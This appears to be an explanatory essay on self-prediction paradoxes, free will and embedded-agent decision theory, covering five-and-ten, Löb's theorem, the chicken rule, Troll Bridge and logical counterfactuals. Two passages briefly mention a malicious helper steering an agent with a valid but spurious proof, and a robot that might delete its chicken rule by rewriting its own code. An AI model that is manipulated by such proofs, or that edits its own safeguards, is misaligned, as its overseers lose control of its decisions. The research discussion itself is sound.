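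Let $P$ be the prediction on the slip and $A$ her act, with 1 for porridge and 0 for prunes. She does the opposite of what the slip predicts, so $A = 1-P$. The engineer keeps a private prediction $P^*$, which can always equal $A$ because it has no effect on her. The predictor's slip is correct only if $P = A$, but then $P = 1-P$, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The philosopher Michael Scriven discussed a similar case in 1965 and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. But a few lines of code that read a predicted 0 or 1 and output the other would also make every prediction wrong. Takács goes further and argues that the paradox makes determinism self-contradictory. This doesn't follow from the breakfast case, since the engineer can derive every event in it, including the predictor's failure. The predictor fails because its slip influences the choice it has to predict,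 so more computing power wouldn't help. It could succeed by handing over the slip too late for her to react, but that would hardly count as predicting.

If she always did what the slip told her, either prediction would be correct, and the predictor would in effect choose her breakfast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called such predictions self-fulfilling prophecies. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

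### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The equation $P = 1-P$ has a solution, 1/2, but it doesn't correspond to any breakfast she could choose. Forecasts of quantities can take intermediate values. In 1954, Herbert Simon in one paper, and his colleagues Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another, showed that this often allows a public forecast to be correct even though people react to it.

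Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast $p$ of the turnout in an election, and people are less likely to vote if they expect many others to. The actual turnout is

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

If the pollster publishes 0.8, only 0.4 of the voters turn out, and if the pollster publishes 0.4, turnout is 0.6. A correct forecast must equal the turnout it produces, so $p = 0.8-0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.8/1.5 \approx 0.533$.

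Such a value exists whenever $f$ is continuous. Turnout can't be below 0 or above 1, so $f(p)-p$ is at least 0 when $p=0$ and at most 0 when $p=1$. Since $f$ has no jumps, the difference must be 0 for some $p$ from 0 to 1. The pollster still has to know $f$ well enough to find such a value, and there may be more than one.

If people's reaction to a forecast jumps at some point, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose turnout is 0.7 after any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.3 after any higher one. Every forecast is then wrong. The contrary woman's reaction has the same kind of jump. If she instead reacted by degrees, choosing porridge with probability $1-p$ after hearing that its probability was $p$, an announcement of 1/2 would be correct. Similarly, a reflective oracle can answer the "liar" program consistently only by tossing a fair coin.

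### MacKay's argument

Most people are not so contrary, but Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, argued that every free choice has something in common with hers. Coghill's *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s Contribution to Theology and Science* (2023) traces the idea to a thought experiment about inspecting one's own brain, which MacKay presented around 1952 to a small club of scientists to which he and Alan Turing belonged. MacKay set out the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960.

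MacKay assumes for the sake of argument that the brain is deterministic, and that any change in what a person believes involves a change in her brain. A super-scientist examines a woman's brain without disturbing it, finds it in state $B$, and calculates that she will choose porridge. The scientist is right to believe that her brain is in state $B$. But if she came to believe this herself, her brain would change and no longer be in state $B$. The scientist also based the prediction on the brain of someone who hadn't heard it. If she hears it, she may still choose porridge, but the calculation no longer shows that she will.

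In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay uses this to distinguish voluntary from involuntary acts. If someone tells her she is about to sneeze, she can't stop it once the sneeze is far enough advanced. But a prediction that she is about to choose porridge becomes, when she hears it, "merely an invitation to choose how to act". He did not think physical randomness in the brain would make her choice any freer; if anything, it would make her feel less in control.

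MacKay concluded that no account of her future choice has an unconditional claim on her assent. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) defines unconditional assent as assent to which someone is logically committed once she accepts the theory and data behind a claim. For example, anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the relevant observations must accept the dates these give for future eclipses. In a later exchange with the philosopher William Hasker, MacKay turned this into two questions: would she be correct if she believed the claim, and would she be incorrect if she disbelieved it?

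| Claim | Correct if she believes it? | Incorrect if she disbelieves it? |
|---|---|---|
| There will be an eclipse on a certain date | Yes | Yes |
| She will choose porridge (calculated as if she hears nothing) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| She will choose porridge (calculated as if she hears and believes this) | Yes | Not necessarily |

The answer to both questions is a definite yes only for the eclipse. MacKay concluded that the person's future is open for her until she makes up her mind, even if her brain is completely deterministic.

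### Replies to MacKay

MacKay thought that a scientist who tried to correct a prediction for its own effect would then have to correct for the effect of that correction, and so on without end. Helmut Fink objects in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that the scientist could instead solve for a prediction that already includes its own effects. He offers this as a fallible intuition, but the turnout example supports it. If the pollster starts from 0.8 and keeps correcting, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, approaching 0.533. If turnout were $1-p$, a pollster who started from 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. So an endless series of corrections doesn't rule out a correct announcement, and whether one exists depends on how the person reacts.

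MacKay accepted that a scientist might find a prediction that would come true if she believed it (the last row of the table), but he answered that she could also disbelieve it without making a mistake. Coghill replies that she might be unable to disbelieve it. For example, a scientist could tell Coghill at a hotel that he was about to have a full English breakfast without beans, and he would believe it because he would never have beans. MacKay also defined a free choice as one where the person could falsify any prediction of it, and she couldn't falsify a prediction like this one.

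Hasker complained that MacKay had set up the test so that nothing could pass it, which would make the argument a tautology. That may be too strong. Suppose a woman would choose porridge no matter what she was told or believed about it. "She will choose porridge" then passes both parts of the test. MacKay would have to say that her choice is not voluntary, which seems wrong if she simply likes porridge.

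Other critics disliked the idea that a prediction could be true for the scientist but not for her. C. J. F. Williams insisted that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. MacKay answered that we could call the prediction "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for her until after the event. In 1971 John Watkins proposed adding the missing condition to the prediction, so that it becomes something like "if nobody tells her, she will choose porridge". She can accept this as readily as the scientist can.

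MacKay didn't accept the amendment, but he conceded in his reply that she has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction. If she thought she could falsify their secret expectations, she would be deluding herself. Given this concession, Watkins's version seems better. "She will choose porridge" is part of the objective description of the world and is true for everyone, including her. But she may be unable to come to believe it without making it false. Fink likewise concludes that she merely lacks knowledge that the observers have.

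Coghill also accuses MacKay of a fallacy about necessity. The laws of nature make it necessary that if her brain is in state $B$, she performs act $A$, or $\Box(B \to A)$, where $\Box$ means "necessarily". It doesn't follow that if her brain is in state $B$, she necessarily performs $A$, or $B \to \Box A$. So her choice of breakfast isn't strictly inevitable, even for the scientist. Coghill thinks a version of the argument stated in terms of possible worlds avoids the problem.

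MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, extends his argument to conversations. If two people are each forming a picture of the other, a full description of either person's brain must include details that depend on what the other is thinking. He concludes that their joint future can be indeterminate for both of them until they settle it by talking. Reflective oracles give some reason for caution about this conclusion, because they let two agents predict each other correctly, if necessary by making both act at random.

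### A limit on measuring oneself

MacKay's argument depends on what happens when a person comes to believe something. In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a larger system that contains the observer. This more general limit applies to any measuring device, even one that has no beliefs and makes no choices.

The proof assumes that the whole system has at least two states, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only outside the observer. It also assumes that a reading must be consistent with what it indicates, meaning that if the observer's state $a$ indicates that the whole system is in state $s$, then the observer must be in state $a$ when the system is in $s$.

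Write $s|_O$ for the observer's part of state $s$. Suppose that the observer could identify both states exactly, with $a$ indicating $s$ and $a'$ indicating $s'$. Then

$$a = s|_O = s'|_O = a'.$$

The middle step holds because $s$ and $s'$ differ only outside the observer. But then the same reading indicates two different states, so the observer hasn't distinguished them.

For example, suppose a robot has two bits of memory, and the only other thing in its world is a lamp. This world has eight possible states, but the memory has only four. The robot can use its first bit to record whether the lamp is on. In four of the eight states, this record is accurate, and the state of the memory is enough to identify the state of the whole world. In the other four, the record is wrong, and the robot has no memory state left to indicate that. A second robot outside this world could distinguish all eight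 states if it had at least three bits of memory.

The theorem holds whether or not the laws are deterministic, and whether the physics is classical or quantum. It also has less to do with choice than MacKay's argument does, since it applies to a thermometer and to a woman who always eats what the slip tells her to. The theorem alone doesn't prevent her from predicting her breakfast, because she may not need a complete description of herself to predict it.

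### Can she predict her choice while she is making it?

So far, someone else has made the prediction. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that deliberation, in Levi's slogan, "crowds out prediction", so a person can't even assign probabilities to her own options while she is deliberating.

Their best-known argument treats a probability as a betting rate. If someone would pay up to 3 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars when it rains, we can take her probability of rain to be 0.3. Now suppose that porridge is worth 5 dollars to the woman and prunes are worth 3, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if she eats prunes. If she buys the ticket for $q$ dollars and eats prunes, she ends up with $3+10-q$ dollars, and if she refuses the ticket and eats porridge, she ends up with 5. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 8 dollars for the ticket, as if her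 probability of eating prunes were 0.8.

But if the ticket pays 100 dollars, she should pay up to 98, which suggests a probability of 0.98. If it pays only 1 dollar, she shouldn't buy it at any price. For a prize of $R$ dollars, where $R$ is more than 2, the highest price she should pay divided by the prize is $(R-2)/R$. This rate depends on the size of the prize and on how much she likes each food, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to eat prunes. For a 10-dollar ticket on porridge, she should pay up to 10 dollars. The rates for the two 10-dollar tickets are therefore 0.8 and 1, which add up to 1.8, but the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

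Spohn and Levi also argue that she has no use for such probabilities. To compare her options, she needs to know what would happen if she took each one, not how likely she is to take it. Levi adds that if she is certain she will choose rationally and knows what she prefers, she can infer that she won't eat prunes. Prunes are then no longer a real option for her, and she has nothing left to deliberate about.

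James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz rejected the thesis in 2002, as did Alan Hájek in 2016. The basic reply to the betting argument is that a bet is a bad way to measure this kind of belief, because offering the bet can change the belief. A hot thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop still had a temperature before anyone measured it. Similarly, before someone offered her money to eat prunes, the woman might have been fairly sure she would eat porridge.

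Probabilities for one's own choices can also be useful. If the cook wants to know whether the porridge will run out, and that depends on whether she chooses it, she has to consider how likely she is to choose it. Without a probability for her own choice, she couldn't assign one to anything that depends on it.

They matter to some causal decision theorists too. Suppose she likes both foods equally, and a friend who guesses her breakfast correctly nine times out of ten has hidden a dollar under the dish he expects her not to choose. If she gives porridge a probability of $x$, the probability that the dollar is under the prunes is

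$$0.9x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.$$

At $x=0.9$, this probability is 0.82, so the prunes look better. As she inclines towards the prunes, $x$ falls, and at $x=0.1$ the probability is 0.18, so the porridge looks better. Her deliberation can settle only at $x=1/2$. Brian Skyrms developed a theory of deliberation in which people repeatedly revise the probabilities of their own acts in this way. Like the pollster, she has to find a forecast that stays correct after she takes it into account.

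In his 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce follows Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman in arguing that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If she comes to believe that she will choose porridge, this belief can help to bring the choice about, and a belief that she would choose prunes could have done the same. So she can be sure of what she will do and still think that it is up to her. This seems a good answer to Levi, although it doesn't cover a prediction that she accepts on someone else's word.

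Fink agrees that a person can't weigh up her options while she is thinking about a correct prediction of what she will choose. But she can know the prediction without always having it in mind, so she could deliberate when she isn't thinking about it. He admits that this would make for a slightly "schizophrenic" stream of consciousness.

### Starting from the agent

Most of these arguments start from a deterministic world and concern how much room it leaves for choice. Jessica Taylor, who worked with Fallenstein and Christiano on reflective oracles, instead starts from an agent that observes, computes and acts, and tries to define causation and physics from there. She calls her approach "critical" because, following Karl Popper, she treats beliefs as conjectures that observations might refute, and "agential" because she assumes from the start that the agent can act.

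An agent can falsify the statement "I will take action A" by taking action B, so Taylor concludes that the statement can't be a law for the agent. Replacing A with the output of a known program doesn't help, because the agent can run the program and then do something else. The contrary woman defies predictions in the same way, but Taylor's argument requires only that the agent can do this, not that it habitually does.

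"If I take action A, I will observe O" is different because the agent can't make it false if it is true. If it is false, the agent can find this out by taking action A. An agent can therefore have laws about the consequences of its actions. Taylor defines causation in a similar way. "If someone strikes this match, it will light" is testable only for an agent that can strike the match.

Physical laws are the next step. Suppose the agent can drop an object from any height it likes, and a camera records the object's height every millisecond. The law of constant gravity implies that after $t$ seconds the height is

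$$h(t) = h_0 - \tfrac12 g t^2,$$

where $h_0$ is the starting height and $g$ is about 9.81 metres per second squared. If the agent drops the object from 2 metres, the camera should record a height of 774 millimetres after half a second. If the law fails for some starting height, the agent can choose that height and discover the failure. With only this equipment, it can test the law for this setup but not for the whole universe.

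Finally, the agent may suspect that it runs on a particular computer, C. Taylor counts this as false if, under some policy the agent could adopt, C would at some point receive a different observation or take a different action from the agent. By this standard, the agent can run on several computers at once, so copies cause no special difficulty.

This hypothesis seems to lead back to the original problem, but an agent that runs on C can't simulate C to see what it will do and then do the opposite. To find out what C does at step 1,000, the agent has to simulate 1,000 steps, and C itself has passed step 1,000 by the time the simulation gets there.

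A much faster computer outside could run a copy of C and show the agent the result in advance. But the copy has to receive the same inputs as the agent, including the announcement of its own act. The announcement must therefore still be correct once the agent has seen it, and no such announcement exists for a contrary agent. Taylor concludes that this attempt at a paradox fails too. Some agents can still learn their act in advance. If program A always goes left, whatever it sees, the fast computer can correctly announce "left". The program might even be able to prove this about itself without simulating every step.

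A common objection to similar philosophical accounts of causation is that they make it too subjective. If causation depends on agents, a world without people would seem to have no causes. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, reply with a physical model of a non-human agent. It has sensors, actuators that do work on its surroundings, and a learning machine that models how the sensors and actuators are correlated. They argue that agents with the same abilities and orientation in time will agree about what causes what. Causal claims are then objective in the sense that all such agents share them, although an agent with different abilities might divide the world into causes and effects differently.

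A determinist might object to Taylor's starting point instead. A commenter in *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* points out that agents in a deterministic universe can still refute theories. They can drop two objects of different weights, see them land together, and conclude that heavier objects don't fall faster. To discuss experiments that nobody runs, we need statements like "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". The determinist can accept these without accepting "I could have run it".

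Taylor replies that two theories really differ only if they make different predictions in some possible situation, and finding that situation involves making choices. If one theory implies that all swans are white and another that a certain lake has black ones, the agent has to choose to look in that lake. The agent could instead compare many actual situations, but only by assuming they are alike in the relevant ways. She finds the commenter's two formulations "pretty much equivalent". The commenter answers that they differ, because the first is purely hypothetical and remains meaningful even if the course of the universe was fixed from the start.

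The commenter seems right that an agent can test a theory even if it couldn't have acted differently. If program A always goes left, "I will go left" is true from the beginning, and the robot will never falsify it. But the robot can't decide which way to go by treating that statement as a law. It needs some way to consider going right, and Taylor has made separate proposals about what the robot should suppose about its own source code when it does.

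## A robot that reads its own source code

A robot that has read its own source code can sometimes work out what it will do. To compare its options, it must then consider actions that its code rules out. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go even with an easy choice, the five-and-ten problem. A robot can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets.

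### Choosing by proof

Suppose the world is a computer program, U, that returns the robot's payoff. The robot's program, A, is part of U, and the robot has the text of both. It could look for proofs of statements like "if A returns 10, then U returns 10" and take the option with the highest payoff it can prove. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes such a method, called proof-based updateless decision theory.

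The method is attractive because the robot doesn't first have to locate itself in the world. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies it to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about a reliable predictor. One box contains 1,000 dollars. The predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in a second box if it expects the robot to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The program U runs A twice, once to fill the second box and once to make the choice. Let 1 stand for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both. It follows from the text of U that

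$$A=1\to U=1{,}000{,}000,\qquad A=2\to U=1{,}000,$$

so the robot takes only the second box and gets the million. Nobody has to tell it that the predictor runs a copy of its program, because the proof covers every place where A occurs.

### Five dollars or ten dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, U simply returns whatever A returns. Demski and Garrabrant give the robot this program:

1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form $(A=5\to U=x)\wedge(A=10\to U=y)$, where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
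2. If the search finds a proof with $x>y$, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

Because of Löb's theorem, the robot always takes the five if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is surprising because taking five yields 5 and taking ten yields 10, so it seems that no proof with $x>y$ should exist and the robot should take the ten.

### Löb's theorem

The robot's proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove. Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then PA proves $P$. In symbols,

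$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to its own provability. Logicians have a standard way to construct a sentence for which PA proves

$$\Psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\Psi\to P).$$

Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. Then PA proves $\Box\Psi\to P$, because this is equivalent to $\Psi$. PA also proves $\Box\Psi$, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that PA can reproduce. Together these imply $P$, so if $\Psi$ is provable, $P$ is too. In symbols, this is $\Box\Psi\to\Box P$.

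We can formalize this argument in PA. We assumed that PA also proves $\Box P\to P$, so it proves $\Box\Psi\to P$. This is equivalent to $\Psi$, so PA proves $\Psi$. It therefore also proves $\Box\Psi$, and $P$ follows.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If $P$ is a contradiction, $\Box P\to P$ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

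### A proof that the ten is worth nothing

Let $P$ be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0":

$$P=(A=5\to U=5)\wedge(A=10\to U=0).$$

Suppose PA proves $P$ and the robot's search is long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5. U then returns 5 too, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't return 10, and in standard logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So $P$ is true.

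This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so it can be formalized in PA, and PA proves $\Box P\to P$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $P$, so the robot finds a proof and takes the five.

The proof is valid. PA also proves the sensible statement that if A returns 10, then U returns 10. The two statements are compatible because A doesn't return 10. But A searches only for a proof that supports taking the five, so it never compares the two. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof "spurious".

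Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, but the robot only searches for proofs up to some maximum length $k$. A bounded version of the theorem covers this case. Let $P_k$ be the sentence $P$ for a robot that searches up to length $k$. Suppose PA proves that, for all large enough $k$, if $P_k$ has a proof of length at most $k$, then $P_k$ is true. Then, for all large enough $k$, $P_k$ has such a proof. Andrew Critch derived this result in 2019 from assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a weaker assumption is enough.

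The same reasoning can help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and *Math for AI safety* both apply it to programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The programs don't need to be copies of each other. Löb's theorem makes some self-fulfilling sentences provable, whether or not the result is good for the agent.

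Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by giving the robot a program that treats the two bills differently. If the robot instead tries short proofs first and accepts the first one it finds about both payoffs, it takes the ten, because the sensible proof is very short. But if we replace U with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse, the sensible proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the robot may find the spurious proof first.

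The robot can't protect itself by checking proofs more carefully either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that gets a proof from someone else. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious helper can therefore manipulate the agent with a proof that is valid but spurious.

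### One action from outside, two from inside

$P$ is harmless to the engineer upstairs, who has the text of both programs and can work out that A returns 5. "If A returns 10, then U returns 0" is then true because its premise is false, and it would be true whatever it said about U. The engineer has no use for it. The robot goes wrong because it uses such a sentence to decide what A returns.

It still seems obvious to us that the robot would have got ten dollars if it had taken the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside. We first described U and then supplied a program for the robot, and we can try another program if that one does badly. So we have divided the world into an agent and the rest of the world, with a gap where the agent goes. The robot can't observe how the rest of the world would respond to a different agent, because only one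 agent is ever in the gap.

*decisions with non logical counterfactuals request for input* traces the problem to the word "I" in "what would happen if I took this action?". The word refers both to the actual agent, whose code returns 5, and to an imagined agent that takes the ten.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows that she will take the ten might think that she would have to be blind to take the five. That prediction is strange but harmless, because she still expects the five to be worse. A formal agent can get stuck taking the five, because it knows that it will take the five and makes equally strange predictions about the ten. Demski and Garrabrant think that people must be doing something we don't yet understand. They add that even if counterfactuals are merely subjective inventions of the agent, we would still need to explain how intelligent agents use them to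 make decisions.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

A natural suggestion is that the robot should never be certain what it will do, since it can't know its hardware perfectly even if it knows its source code perfectly. The "grain of uncertainty" that Meulemans and colleagues require has a similar effect, because it prevents ratios of $0/0$.

But a well-defined ratio can still be a poor guide. Suppose the robot at the two doors always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens one time in a million. The probability of finding the charger given that it goes right is then well defined, but it is the probability for a robot with damaged circuits. If a damaged robot would probably fall down the stairs, going right looks bad even if the charger is there. The spurious proof may also remain possible, because a robot that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem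 can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

The robot could instead explore at random, taking each bill with some small probability $\varepsilon$ whatever it believes. If it faces the choice often enough, it will learn from experience that the ten is worth 10 dollars. But it must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the rest.

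An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when its exploration is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A theft that results from random exploration may go well for the guard, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not think it worth punishing. But if the guard concludes that stealing is a good idea and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see that in the code and won't hire the guard.

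### Playing chicken with the universe

The robot can also block the spurious proof directly. The program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* begins with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If there is a proof that the robot won't take some action, the robot immediately takes that action. It compares payoffs only if it finds no such proof. The robot has an oracle that determines whether any given statement is provable, so it won't miss a proof of this kind.

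Suppose PA proved that A doesn't return 10. The rule would then make A return 10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the robot never has to apply the rule. But PA can easily prove that if A returns 10, then U returns 10. If it could also prove that if A returns 10, then U returns 0, it could conclude that A doesn't return 10. So there is no proof that taking the ten yields 0, and the robot takes the ten.

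MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. For these agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

However, the robot is deliberately undermining its self-knowledge, and it might delete the chicken rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also has an odd effect on how the robot compares its options. Suppose it is going to take the ten. PA can't rule out that it will take the five, but only because PA can't prove that the chicken rule will never apply. So when the robot considers taking the five, it is in effect considering a case in which its logic has failed.

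### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that exploits this oddity. In the version that Abram Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

$$U=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is consistent,}\\ -10 & \text{if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent,}\\ 0 & \text{if the agent doesn't cross.}\end{cases}$$

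The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, which is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. But it doesn't cross, even though crossing should be worth 10 if PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe.

Let $Q$ be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is $-10$". Suppose PA proves $Q$, and the agent crosses anyway. Then the agent must also have found a proof that crossing has a better payoff. PA then proves that crossing has two different payoffs, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check the search that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is $-10$. So if $Q$ is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $Q$, and the agent takes the stream.

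One reader thought the agent was being sensible. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which would require it to prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case the agent should not cross. Demski accepts that an agent that relies entirely on proofs can't be expected to cross. But he is troubled that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up, when it should not know.

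He finds the problem more serious for an agent that weighs probabilities. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth $0.99\times10-0.01\times10=9.8$. Suppose this agent is certain of everything PA proves and follows its own chicken rule, which tells it to cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule.

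Suppose PA proves that crossing yields $-10$. The agent then expects $-10$ from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. As before, the claim that crossing yields $-10$ follows from its own provability, so PA proves it. The agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion, whatever probability it would otherwise have given to the chicken rule applying. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a dollar.

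Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes crossings that result from exploration. An agent that discovers proofs gradually may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 with each crossing, then find the proof and never cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that starts out optimistic will keep crossing, because it doesn't reason about proofs.

In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, one commenter suggested that the agent's reasoning is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent itself. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed and gave the example of a chess player who could sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She notices that players who put their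 queens in danger are mostly poor, and infers that if she did so, she would be a poor player and would bungle the checkmate. An onlooker might reasonably make this inference, but the player shouldn't use it to reject a winning move.

### Logical counterfactuals

These examples suggest that the robot needs a better account of "if I took the ten". A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a program returned something other than what it actually returns. In Taylor's example, a robot takes action X, then later simulates its own program and finds that the program always returns X in that situation. The robot remembers being able to take action Y, but a world in which the same program returns Y on the same input is contradictory, like a world in which $7\times9=64$.

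Philosophers call conditionals about impossible situations counterpossibles. On David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, including both "if A had returned 10, the robot would have got ten dollars" and "if A had returned 10, the robot would have got nothing". Other philosophers have tried to improve on this theory, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution.

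*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that an ideal agent inside its environment needs a decision theory based on counterpossibles. One attempt uses proof search, and the other uses graphs. In a causal graph, we consider a different action by cutting the arrows into it and then following the arrows out of it. An agent could try the same with a graph of computations, but as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes, it then needs a way to tell how a change in A would affect every other program. For example, the predictor's copy of A should change along with A, but the product $7\times9$ shouldn't.

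If A doesn't return 10, PA can prove that taking the ten yields any amount. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the real consequence might have a much shorter proof than the spurious ones. Eisenstat answered this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with an early form of Troll Bridge in which the wrong consequence has the short proof. He calls the reasoning in that proof "causally backwards". It goes from the agent's action to the success of the proof search, and from there to the inconsistency of PA, although the search causes the action. Cutting the arrows into the action would prevent this, but Eisenstat says we don't yet have a good way to do it in logic.

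Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, also depends on logical counterfactuals. An agent using it calculates what would happen if its decision function returned each possible output. But the function returns only one of them, so the other suppositions are false, and an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove them false.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, avoids the question by describing decisions with structural equations, which give an outcome for every action whether or not the agent takes it. Under his "personal decision theory", agents should maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. He evaluates a decision theory by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow it, and shows that under certain assumptions his theory does best. This separates the agent's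 model from the facts used to judge it. But the robot with the two bills has only the text of A and U, so it would still have to derive the equation for the action it won't take.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is misguided, because anyone reasoning about a contradictory world can soon prove any statement. She has described two ways to do without them.

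| Approach | What the robot supposes when it considers taking the ten |
|---|---|
| **Logical counterfactuals** | Program A returns 10, although it actually returns 5 |
| **Counterfactual nonrealism** | For all the robot knows at present, program A returns 10 |
| **Policy-dependent source code** | The robot runs a different program, which returns 10 |

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it receives, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what program A will return, so it has several possibilities to consider. It can ask what follows if it takes the ten and choose on that basis. Proof-based decision theory does essentially this.

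The open options disappear once the robot, or anyone else, has done enough computing. An engineer with a faster computer may already know that A returns 5, so "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is trivially true for him. Taylor sees this as a drawback because one agent then has difficulty judging another's choice. One reader replied that the two views are not equally good, since the agent that knows more is closer to the truth. The reader is right about what A returns, but the engineer's extra knowledge doesn't help him judge whether the robot chose well.

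Taylor acknowledges that nonrealism also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. If the robot becomes sure of its action too early, its certainty can be self-fulfilling. She thinks a nonrealist probably needs the chicken rule, which makes Troll Bridge a problem as well.

Demski objected that she had chosen the wrong kind of "if". In logic, "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true whenever A doesn't return 10. He would use conditional beliefs instead and, like the philosopher Alan Hájek, treat them as basic rather than define them as a ratio of two probabilities. The robot could then expect ten dollars on the condition that it takes the ten, even if it is certain that it won't.

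Demski developed this idea in 2021. In his view, an agent's expectations about its options should match its ordinary conditional expectations, because otherwise a bookmaker can exploit the difference. But the two need not match in every hypothetical case the agent considers. In Troll Bridge, the agent could suppose that PA proves crossing to be disastrous and still expect crossing to go well. It might then cross in that case, which would block the argument that uses Löb's theorem. He didn't have a worked-out theory that produces this behavior.

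### Policy-dependent source code

In Taylor's other alternative, the robot supposes that if it had acted differently, its code would have been different. Suppose it reads that its code is A and then takes the five. If it had taken the ten after reading this, its policy would have been different. One program can't produce two policies, so its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have read "B" instead. The world in which it takes the ten is therefore consistent, but the robot in that world runs different code.

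This gives up the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions. The code that the robot reads in the morning now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do in the afternoon. But the spurious proof is no longer a problem, because although PA may prove that program A returns 5, the robot doesn't expect to be running A if it takes the ten. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

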